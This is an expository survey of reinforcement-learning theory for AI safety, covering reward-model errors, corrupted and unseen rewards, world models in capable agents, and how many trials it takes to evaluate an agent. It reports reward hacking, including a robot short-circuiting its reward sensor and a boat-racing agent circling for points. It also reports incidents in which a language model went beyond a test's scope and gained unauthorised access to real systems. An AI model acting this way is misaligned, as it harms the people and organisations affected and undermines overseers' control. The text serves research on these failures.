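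Suppose people make a million comparisons between long answers with a source and long answers without one, but only one between a long answer and a short one. They have a 27% chance of preferring the long answer in that one comparison. If they do, the maximum-likelihood estimate treats length as an advantage, and the policy may give long answers, losing about 1 unit of reward each time. More comparisons of the first kind don't help, because both answers are long.

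A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. It estimates accurately how much a source adds, so it can reliably rank a short answer with a source above one without. Its estimate for long answers is based on only one comparison, so it subtracts a large penalty from that estimate. Its loss shrinks to zero as the comparisons accumulate, because they cover the one feature that makes the best answer good.

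Such penalties are difficult to calculate for a large language model, so Chen and colleagues build the caution into the fitting of the reward model. Among reward functions that explain the comparisons about equally well, their method favours those that imply less improvement over a baseline policy. Without the baseline, the learner could satisfy the preference for low rewards by lowering the free constants. If the learner can collect new comparisons, the method is optimistic instead and favours reward functions that imply more improvement.

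For the optimistic version with d features, regret over T comparisons grows as √(dT), so it needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons. However, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and with their ratio to the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that weight is 0.1, the factor multiplies the number of comparisons by about 3 × 10¹⁰.

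Part of this difficulty is real. When the better answer's reward is higher by 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and when it is higher by 11, about once in 60,000. Telling these two gaps apart takes a very large number of comparisons, though the distinction rarely matters for the policy.

Ranking answers correctly is easier. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model ranks correctly. This bound is the share of pairs whose true rewards differ by at least some margin, minus an error term. The error term is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, shrinks with more data, and is larger when few comparisons link one group of answers to another.

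### Scoring every step or only the result

People can judge each step of a task or only its result. Judging every step of a long mathematical argument takes much more work, so it matters how much the extra judgments help the learner.

Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of 40 steps, and a record contains many random runs with their total rewards. A given sequence of 40 choices appears in only about one in 10¹² runs, but each individual choice appears in about half of them. If the total is a sum of step rewards, the learner can therefore work out how much each choice adds.

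Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this works in general. The learner fits a reward for each state and action so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and uses any method that needs them. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most of order

√(H³ C log(number of candidate reward functions/δ) / n).

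Here n is the number of runs, and C measures how well the record covers the individual states and actions that the policy uses. C is 2 in the example. For a million candidate reward functions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁸ runs, ignoring constants. An argument that requires the record to cover whole sequences gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ runs.

As with other fixed records, covering one good policy is enough if the learner is pessimistic.

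In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how many extra runs are needed when only the result is scored, for step rewards between 0 and 1. With good coverage, scoring only the result takes order H⁴/ε² runs, and no method can do better. The lower bound for scoring every step is H³/ε², so the difference is a factor of H, or 100 for a task with 100 steps.

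A rough calculation explains the fourth power. A single score for the whole run can vary by up to H, so after n runs the learner knows the effect of one choice only to within about H/√n. Errors of that size at each of the H steps add up to H²/√n, which equals ε when n is H⁴/ε². Ren and Xie get the same dependence on H and coverage when people only compare pairs of runs, apart from constants that depend on how far apart two total rewards can be.

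*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the agent explores for itself, the number of episodes it needs grows with coverability, a measure of how many different states and actions policies can reach. For total rewards between 0 and 1, this number is of order coverability × H³/ε², multiplied by the complexity of the function classes. The agent has to estimate rewards and values together, because if it first fits a reward model and then uses that model to explore, it can get stuck where it collects no useful data.

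The same paper describes two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d parameters. An agent that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only the sum needs a number exponential in d. With only the sum, the problem becomes as hard as finding a hidden direction in d-dimensional space when nearly every guess earns the same reward.

These results are consistent because they assume different things. The guarantees of Jia and colleagues require good coverage of states and actions, and those of Chen, Jia and colleagues require low coverability. Their two-step tasks have too many different actions to meet either condition. They are learnable only because the step rewards have a simple form, and adding the rewards together hides that form.

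Coverage is not enough when the goal isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a run earns 1 if all 40 steps are correct and 0 otherwise. Almost every random run earns 0, as with the lock without a display. Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs needed can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even though each correct choice appears in half the runs. For 40 steps, getting the average loss below 1/8 can take about 2.7 × 10¹¹ runs. If one of the two actions is correct at each step, a single run with every step marked right or wrong is enough to identify all the correct actions.

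Learning also depends on the recorded runs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 45% of its runs, so the effect of a wrong step is easy to see. Ren and Xie show that learning is feasible for some goals of this kind when different step rewards lead to clearly different results in the recorded runs.

Developers can sometimes produce step scores automatically by letting a policy finish the task from each point. Jia and colleagues prove that the correct score for an action is its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Suppose going left leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and going right always leads to 0.8. A policy that chooses at random averages 0.5 after going left and 0.8 after going right. If an agent is rewarded with these averages at both steps, it gets at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 by going left and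 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 by going right, so it goes right and misses the reward of 1. If it is rewarded with advantages instead, it gets at most 0.35 by going left and 0.15 by going right, so it goes left.

### Low error and a useless policy

A reward model can be accurate on almost all of its data and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose good answers have a reward of 0.9, and the model estimates this correctly. One kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is 0, but the model overestimates it by 1. If the model makes no other mistakes, its average error is

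0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001.

The policy with the highest estimated reward gives only this kind of answer. Its true value is 0 instead of 0.9, and the average error on its answers is 1, a thousand times the test error of 0.001. Testing the model on more data from the same source would only confirm the test error.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and assume that training finds a policy optimal for the learned reward.

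A low enough test error guarantees low regret if the data include every state-action pair. For a one-step choice, the error must be below the rarest pair's share of the data times the allowed regret, divided by √2. In the example, limiting regret to 0.5 requires an error below 0.00035. If the rarest kind of answer makes up one in a billion, the same regret limit requires an error below about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The requirement for longer tasks is at least as strict, and Fluri and colleagues prove that it is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

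For a given test error, there may be no dataset that keeps a reward model from overrating some kind of bad answer. Suppose there are 1,000 non-overlapping kinds of bad answer. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one makes up no more than 0.1%. A model with an average error of 0.001 can overestimate the reward for that kind by 1. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a harmful chatbot answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. There are so many such styles that no developer can include enough examples of all of them.

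### What regularisation fixes

RLHF usually includes a penalty, known as KL regularisation, for moving away from the original model. Under the resulting policy, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(estimated reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model.

With β = 0.1, this removes most of the problem in the example. The bad answer's estimated reward is only 0.1 higher than a good answer's, so if the original model gives the bad answer 0.1% of the time, the new policy gives it about 0.27% of the time.

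Now suppose the bad answer appears one time in 10,000 and the model overestimates its reward by 10. The average error is still 0.001. The penalty can no longer stop the policy from giving the bad answer almost every time, because the factor for that answer is e⁹¹ times as large as the one for a good answer. Comparisons may not reveal such an error, since estimated rewards of 10 and 100 both imply that the answer will nearly always win.

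Fluri and colleagues prove that if the test error is small enough, a regularised policy does better than the original model, unless the original is already optimal under the true reward with the penalty. They also prove that for any fixed test error and strength of regularisation, the regularised policy can still be very bad if the original model gives some bad answers rarely enough. This covers RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons and the KL penalty.

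The theorems describe the worst reward model that fits the data, but not how often training produces such a model. Deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts. Fluri considers the results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and does not settle how many real failures such reward models cause.

### Rewards that the agent cannot see

An agent may do something valuable or harmful without receiving feedback, for example because its supervisor has gone home or a sensor covers only some rooms. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) studies this problem. In a monitored MDP, every action has a reward, but a monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for instance by pressing a button. The monitor can hide a reward but never reports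 a false one.

If the monitor never shows a certain reward, no amount of data can determine its value. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. For example, if one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to a result the agent can never see, the agent takes the path to gold, even though the third might lead to something better.

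Neither optimism nor pessimism is enough to find this policy. An optimistic agent would keep trying the third path forever, because its uncertainty never shrinks. A pessimistic agent would avoid anything it hasn't seen yet, including rewards that it could have observed with a little effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it has never seen. It gives each one a bonus based on the highest plausible chance that the monitor will show it. The bonus shrinks with every failed attempt.
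2. In an "optimise" episode, the agent assumes the lowest possible value for every reward that it has never seen. It adds the usual optimistic bonuses for everything else and follows the best policy under these estimates.

Let ρ be the lowest chance of seeing a reward, leaving out rewards that are never visible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent falls more than ε short of the target policy in at most order

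SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. S and A include the monitor's own states and actions. For S = 100, A = 10, H = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this is 10¹² steps if the agent can always see the rewards, and 2 × 10¹³ if it sees them 5% of the time. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove, for a simpler problem with one state, that the factor 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. Like the guarantees for R-max, this one judges the agent only from its current situation.

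In tests, a practical version that spreads the "observe" episodes over the whole run did better than the previous leading algorithm in 43 of 48 environments and about equally well in the other five. In a grid where a button turned on a monitor that showed rewards only 5% of the time, the new version learned to avoid squares whose rewards were never visible, while the older algorithm kept visiting them. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by about 30%.

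### Rewards that are wrong

A false reward is worse than a missing one because the agent has no indication that anything is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers it can get the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper also describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect points by circling through the same targets while losing every race.

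Everitt and colleagues describe each environment by its true rewards and a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each environment with one where the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and changes the corruption function so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent behaves identically in both environments, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. However often the robot tries the shower and baking cakes, it can't tell whether the shower reading is false and baking cakes is good, or the other way round.

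The theorem applies unless the corruption is limited, so Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states give false readings and that designers may have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory.

This is still not enough for an ordinary Bayesian agent, even one that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward. Suppose there are 100 risky states, any two of which may be corrupt, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. After visiting them all, it settles in the one that looks best. In one environment that gives the same readings, that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1, so the agent loses 0.99 per step forever.

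The agent fails because it can only check a state's reward from inside that state, where the reading may be false. Decoupled feedback lets it learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states give false readings, the agent can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the majority of the readings are true.

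In a communicating environment, the expected number of steps this takes is at most

4 × diameter × A^(2 × diameter) × S³.

For the robot with three rooms, this is 8,640 steps. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 10, it is 4 × 10²⁷ steps. The second number is so large mainly because the proof uses an agent that explores at random.

By this standard, learning from other people's actions is only partly protected, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. Stories or careful human evaluations can describe situations far from the agent's own. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state is being evaluated. If people overrate the same behaviour wherever the agent is, the majority of ratings will be wrong too.

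If the agent has no such feedback, it can reduce the damage by not always choosing the state with the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states with readings above a cutoff and stays there. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and true rewards are spread so that at most half the states have a reward below 0.5, at most 10% below 0.1, and so on. With a cutoff of 0.968, at least 32 states qualify and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent then loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average, while an agent that always chooses the highest reading can lose almost all the available reward.

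The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are. In most environments the agent also can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. The policies must get their rewards from different states, or they might all depend on the same false reading. Everitt and colleagues define such an agent, but it has to estimate the value of every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, so they consider it impractical.

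## What a competent agent must have learned

The results so far concern how well an agent can learn to act from data. One can also ask what an agent that already acts well must have learned about its environment.

An agent with only one goal may need to have learned very little about its environment. The robot with three rooms has eight policies that always take the same action in the same room, so knowing which one it follows gives at most three bits of information. With 100 states and 10 actions, the limit is about 332 bits, while the transition function has 100,000 entries. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much a policy of this kind reveals and relates it to partial world models. An agent that can pursue many goals reveals far more about its environment.

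### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well at enough multi-step goals must have learned the transition function to a certain accuracy. The proof assumes a finite, communicating environment with fixed transition probabilities, and an agent that sees the state, has at least two actions, receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically.

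A sub-goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Linear temporal logic can express all of these goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

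The agent has failure rate f if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. When the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with f = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

For p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if n = 101 and 0.02 if n = 1,001.

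### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose that an advance from the hall now reaches the workshop only 30% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find out from the robot. The observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Advance first. Then advance from the hall 50 times in all, and reach the workshop at most k times.
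- Retreat first. Then advance from the hall 50 times in all, and reach the workshop more than k times.

This goal has 101 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each try. The robot can always get back to the hall, so its only real decision is which option is more likely to succeed, and its first action reveals that decision.

In 50 tries, the robot reaches the workshop 14 times or fewer with probability 44.7%, and 15 times or fewer with probability 56.9%. An optimal robot therefore retreats first for every k up to 14 and advances first from k = 15 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 15 and estimates the chance of reaching the workshop on each try as 15/50, or 0.3. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each k, so nobody has to carry out the 50 tries. The observer can find the switch with about six questions by halving the range of k each time.

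A robot with f = 0.1 must also switch at 15. If it chose the wrong option at k = 14, its chance of success would be 44.7% instead of 55.3%, only 81% of the best possible. With f = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 14 to 16. Even with f = 0.9 it must switch between 11 and 19, which gives an estimate between 0.22 and 0.38. The theorem's bounds are looser (0.07 for f = 0.1 and 0.2 for f = 0.9) because the proof uses an inequality that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

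### Agents that look one step ahead

The procedure needs goals with several sub-goals. A robot that only has to be in the workshop at the next step will advance from the hall whether advancing works 30% or 80% of the time, so it needs to know which action is better but not how often that action works.

Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the next step, we can't use its policy to bound any single transition probability. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

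The older "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) has a similar weakness. It is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues object that it proves something much weaker. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and that policy counts as the model. A policy that takes the same action everywhere would qualify, so "always advance" would be a model of the three rooms.

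### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each state-action pair had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them with goals of up to 600 sub-goals.

The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities. For comparison, the last column gives a rough estimate of the error from counting outcomes in the training data, assuming the steps are spread evenly over the 100 state-action pairs and each outcome has probability 0.2.

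| Training steps | Up to 10 sub-goals | Up to 50 | Up to 600 | Direct count (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Longer goals make the extracted model more accurate, until it is about as accurate as the training data allow. So the procedure seems to recover nearly everything the agent had learned and nothing more.

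Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its failure rate in the theorem's sense was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. But these agents had built explicit models from their data and planned with them, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure and does not show whether an agent without an explicit model would contain an implicit one.

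*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes agents that learned to move a simulated two-joint arm towards four goals without building a model of their environment. The paper extracts such a model from each agent's estimates of long-term reward, which contain more information than its choices. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Policies trained inside the extracted models were close to optimal on three test tasks, including some that required more than moving the fingertip to a position.

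### Agents that choose at random

An agent that sometimes chooses at random can hedge between options, while a deterministic agent has to commit to one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, if f is below 1/2. The proof cannot cover larger values of f, or 1/2 itself, because an agent that chooses between the two options by coin toss always gets at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. In the example with 50 tries, the error bound rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

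Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices and replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average failure rate. Suppose one option has a 75% chance of success and the other 25%. An agent that falls 10% short of the best chance must be picking the worse option 15% of the time. By applying this reasoning to all choices that aren't close to even, Nayebi bounds the average error over all transitions by about

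1.7/√(number of tries) + 1.5 × average failure rate.

With 10,000 tries and an average failure rate of 2%, this is 0.047. More tries can reduce only the first term, since an agent with a low average failure rate may still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

### Environments the agent cannot fully see

Cifuentes shows that the theorem for random choices also holds when the agent sees only unreliable observations, or even when every state looks the same. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all 50 tries. It only has to know which option to choose at the start. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without knowing it has. If they referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know any transition probabilities.

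Nayebi studies goals that do refer to observations. The agent bets on whether it will observe a certain event after a fixed series of actions. Bets at even odds show only whether the event is more likely than not, so an agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. To estimate the probability, the observer asks the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.1%, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07.

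An agent needs memory when the current observation isn't enough to choose the right action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that faces several versions of an environment without being told which one it is in. The paper proves that if two versions require different actions in the same visible state, and any good policy is likely to pass through that state, then a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the versions there. If the memory also contains enough information to predict the values of simple one-step test goals, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it.

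They tested this with a corridor that ends in a fork. In one version of the environment, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one of them. After 5,000 training episodes, an agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, although committing to either branch would have succeeded 50% of the time. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. Training difficulties caused part of the remaining shortfall, since one type of agent with memory reached only 78% even when told which version it was in.

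When the agents first reached the fork, their internal states contained no information about the version. After agents with memory tried a branch and returned, a simple classifier could identify the version from their internal states 97% to 100% of the time. For one of these agents, a decoder predicted the next state at the fork with an error of 17%, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

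### A lower bound on samples

These theorems also set a lower bound on the number of samples an agent needs to become competent. Suppose a learner needs N samples to produce a competent policy with probability at least 1 − δ. An observer can extract a world model from that policy by querying it, without taking more samples from the environment. These N samples were therefore enough to learn the model, so N must be at least the number needed to learn a model of that accuracy.

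Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. They don't give a number of samples, but one can infer a rough figure from their error bound. Estimating a probability p to within ε takes on the order of p(1 − p)/ε² tries. Substituting the bound for ε gives

(n − 1)(1 − f)/2

tries, ignoring constants. The probability p cancels out. For f = 0.1, the formula gives 45 tries for n = 101 and 450 for n = 1,001, so the number grows in proportion to the length of the goals. In the worst case, as with a simulator, every state-action pair needs this many tries, so the total is of order SAn. With 100 states, 10 actions and n = 1,001, that is about 450,000 samples.

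An agent that is competent at every goal in the theorem would need more than this. Sub-goals can refer to sets of states, so the observer could ask about the probability of ending up in any set. Preparing for every set multiplies the figure by about S, as in reward-free exploration.

Another increase comes from the simpler goals that Cifuentes uses, which offer only two sequences. For example, a goal might be to reach the workshop r times in a row or to miss it 50 times in a row. An optimal robot prefers the successes up to r = 14 and the misses from r = 15, which places p between 0.292 and 0.302. For f below 1/2, the error from such goals shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, so the number of samples needed grows almost as fast as n². But even the best policy achieves the goals with r = 14 and r = 15 less than once in 20 million attempts, and few users would care whether an agent came within 10%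 of that success rate.

All these figures are for a learner that starts with no information about the transitions. An agent that already knows all doors in a building work alike, for example, needs fewer samples. If the agent is competent only on average, the bound applies only to its average accuracy.

### Competent at every goal?

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent meets the original assumption for long goals. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a long enough goal on which its failure rate is higher. One reason to expect this is that small shortfalls compound. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible chance of success at each of 50 independent sub-goals has only 0.5% of the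 best possible chance of completing them all.

This undermines the conclusion that an agent with a fixed failure rate must have an almost perfect model if n is large enough, because few agents can keep a fixed failure rate as n grows. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For p = 0.3, f = 0.1 and n = 101, their error bound is 0.03, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. At n = 1,001, their bound is slightly worse than the original because part of it doesn't shrink with n. Their test also needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something the tester already knows about the environment.

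### What the agent may not know

Competent agents can also be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the theorem's error bound at n = 101 and f = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. The event probably won't occur in fifty tries, so the agent bets against it and the observer estimates its probability as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. But a rare transition, such as a 0.1% chance of falling down a building's stairs, may matter most to a user.

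The observer could learn more by letting the agent choose between one try at the rare event and several 30% events in a row. With f = 0.1, the agent would have to prefer five 30% events in a row to the rare event, but prefer the rare event to six of them in a row. The observer could then infer that the rare event's probability is between about 0.07% and 0.27%. An agent that was competent at every goal with 13 sub-goals would therefore have to know roughly how rare the event is, but an agent that had never faced such a choice might not.

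A model of the transitions also leaves out some causal knowledge. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes which variables influence which. This takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. For example, if a motor's temperature and noise level always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing whether either causes the other. It needs that knowledge to predict whether silencing the motor would change its temperature. The 2024 procedure for recovering the causal model requires unlimited exact answers about how the agent would act. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many questions it would take if each answer were a single, possibly random, action.

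Nayebi adds that even a perfect transition function does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time. On each try, a hidden coin toss might decide whether both buttons work or both fail, or it might decide which one of them works. The transition function is the same in both cases. But if the agent pressed the first button and the lamp lit, the second button would also have worked in the first case and would have failed in the second.

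### Information or mechanism

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could calculate the transition probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions. Yamin and colleagues come closer to the mechanism because their theorem is about the agent's internal memory, but showing that this memory differs between two environments falls far short of showing that the agent plans with a model.

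The goals in the proof are also almost direct questions about probabilities, so it is not surprising that an agent that answers them well has learned the probabilities. An agent trained only on ordinary tasks may never have had to learn them. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably work too. The experiment with the simulated arm supports this, since four ordinary goals were enough, but no theorem covers ordinary tasks in general.

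Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors can extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans in environments that people don't understand. But the accuracy of the extracted model depends on the failure rate f. In an environment that nobody can model independently, supervisors would first have to estimate f from trials of the agent.

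## How many trials it takes to evaluate an agent

The average score of a fixed policy is one of the easiest quantities to estimate in reinforcement learning. The evaluator resets the environment, runs the policy for one episode, writes down the total reward and repeats. The episodes are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to their totals. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the average over N episodes is within ε of the policy's true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

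N ≥ H² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of states S or the number of actions A. For 100 steps, an error of 10 and 95% confidence, it gives 185 episodes. Learning a near-optimal policy to the same accuracy takes on the order of 10⁷ episodes, even with only 100 states and 10 actions.

The first section gave a larger figure for evaluating a policy, on the order of S samples, because Chen and colleagues require an accurate value for every starting state. Each state therefore needs its own samples. An evaluator who only wants the average over the usual starting states can skip the other states.

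The number of episodes needed per agent grows slowly with the number of agents. To estimate the scores of 1,000 fixed policies with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, the evaluator needs 530 episodes for each policy, compared with 185 for a single policy. This holds only if the policies don't depend on the test episodes. If developers adjust an agent until it does well on a particular set of episodes, its average on that set is no longer a fair estimate of its score.

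### The distance from the best policy

A score of 50 out of 100 could mean that the agent is bad or that the task is hard. To measure how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy, the evaluator also needs to know that policy's score, which depends on actions the agent may never take.

Suppose an agent always presses the same one of 1,000 buttons, and this button gives a reward half the time. The 738 trials from the first section are enough to estimate the agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points. To find out whether the agent falls 10 points short of the best button, the evaluator must also check whether any of the other 999 gives a reward 60% of the time. Telling 50% from 60% takes at least 81 presses of each button, so the evaluator needs about 81,000 presses in total. For the lock without a display, a few episodes show that a fixed sequence scores 0, but ruling out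 that some other sequence opens the lock takes about 10¹² episodes.

Sometimes the best possible score is obvious, as in an exam where every question has a correct answer. The evaluator can also compare the agent with a person or another agent, which only requires testing both.

Otherwise the evaluator needs an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends policy certificates. A learner calculates these from its own data to limit how far its policy could fall short of the best one. An optimistic learner can produce a certificate by subtracting a cautious estimate of its policy's value from an optimistic estimate of the best value. If these are 62 and 80, the policy falls short by at most 18. The survey advises deploying the policy only once the certificate is below the acceptable loss. But the certificate shrinks only as the learner explores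 the environment, so it shows how much exploration is needed but doesn't reduce that amount.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

An average score can hide rare failures. If an agent's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the evaluator can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Making the same claim with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 clean trials.

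This is already much better than Hoeffding's inequality, which would need about 1.5 million trials for the same claim. It is still weak evidence about an agent that will run a million tasks:

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Expected failures in a million tasks at that limit | Chance of no failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
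| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 58 million | 1 in 19 million | 0.05 | 95% |

To be confident that a million tasks will probably all go well, the evaluator needs about 58 million trials without a failure. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the trials can't show this.

The same problem appears without a confidence formula. Suppose exactly one of 1,003,000 tasks would go wrong, and the evaluator tests 3,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance of testing the bad one is 0.3%.

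A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so it now takes about 4,700 trials to support "below 1 in 1,000". If the developers fix the fault, they have a new policy, and strictly speaking the old trials tested a different agent.

Common failures are much easier to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns the company's language model Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the failure rate in that setting was between about 10% and 36%, with 95% confidence. At the observed rate of 21%, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing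 the problem at least once.

### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator recognises every failure. Both assumptions are often false. If an agent does each of 30 tasks 100 times, and whether it fails depends on the task and not on chance, the 3,000 trials give no more information than 30 would. The upper limit on the share of tasks it fails is then about 3/30, or 10%, rather than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the evaluator notices only half the failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

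Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search can miss a failure. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

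All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, whose setup had connected the model to the internet by mistake. The relevant number of trials is the number of times a model was in that situation. Dividing 4 by all 481 million transcripts would not give a useful failure rate, because most of them showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model no opportunity to fail in this way.

### Extrapolating from near misses

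A test that records only pass or fail discards information. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single test, as will a prompt that never produces one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They use the way the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts to predict failures that a small test doesn't show.

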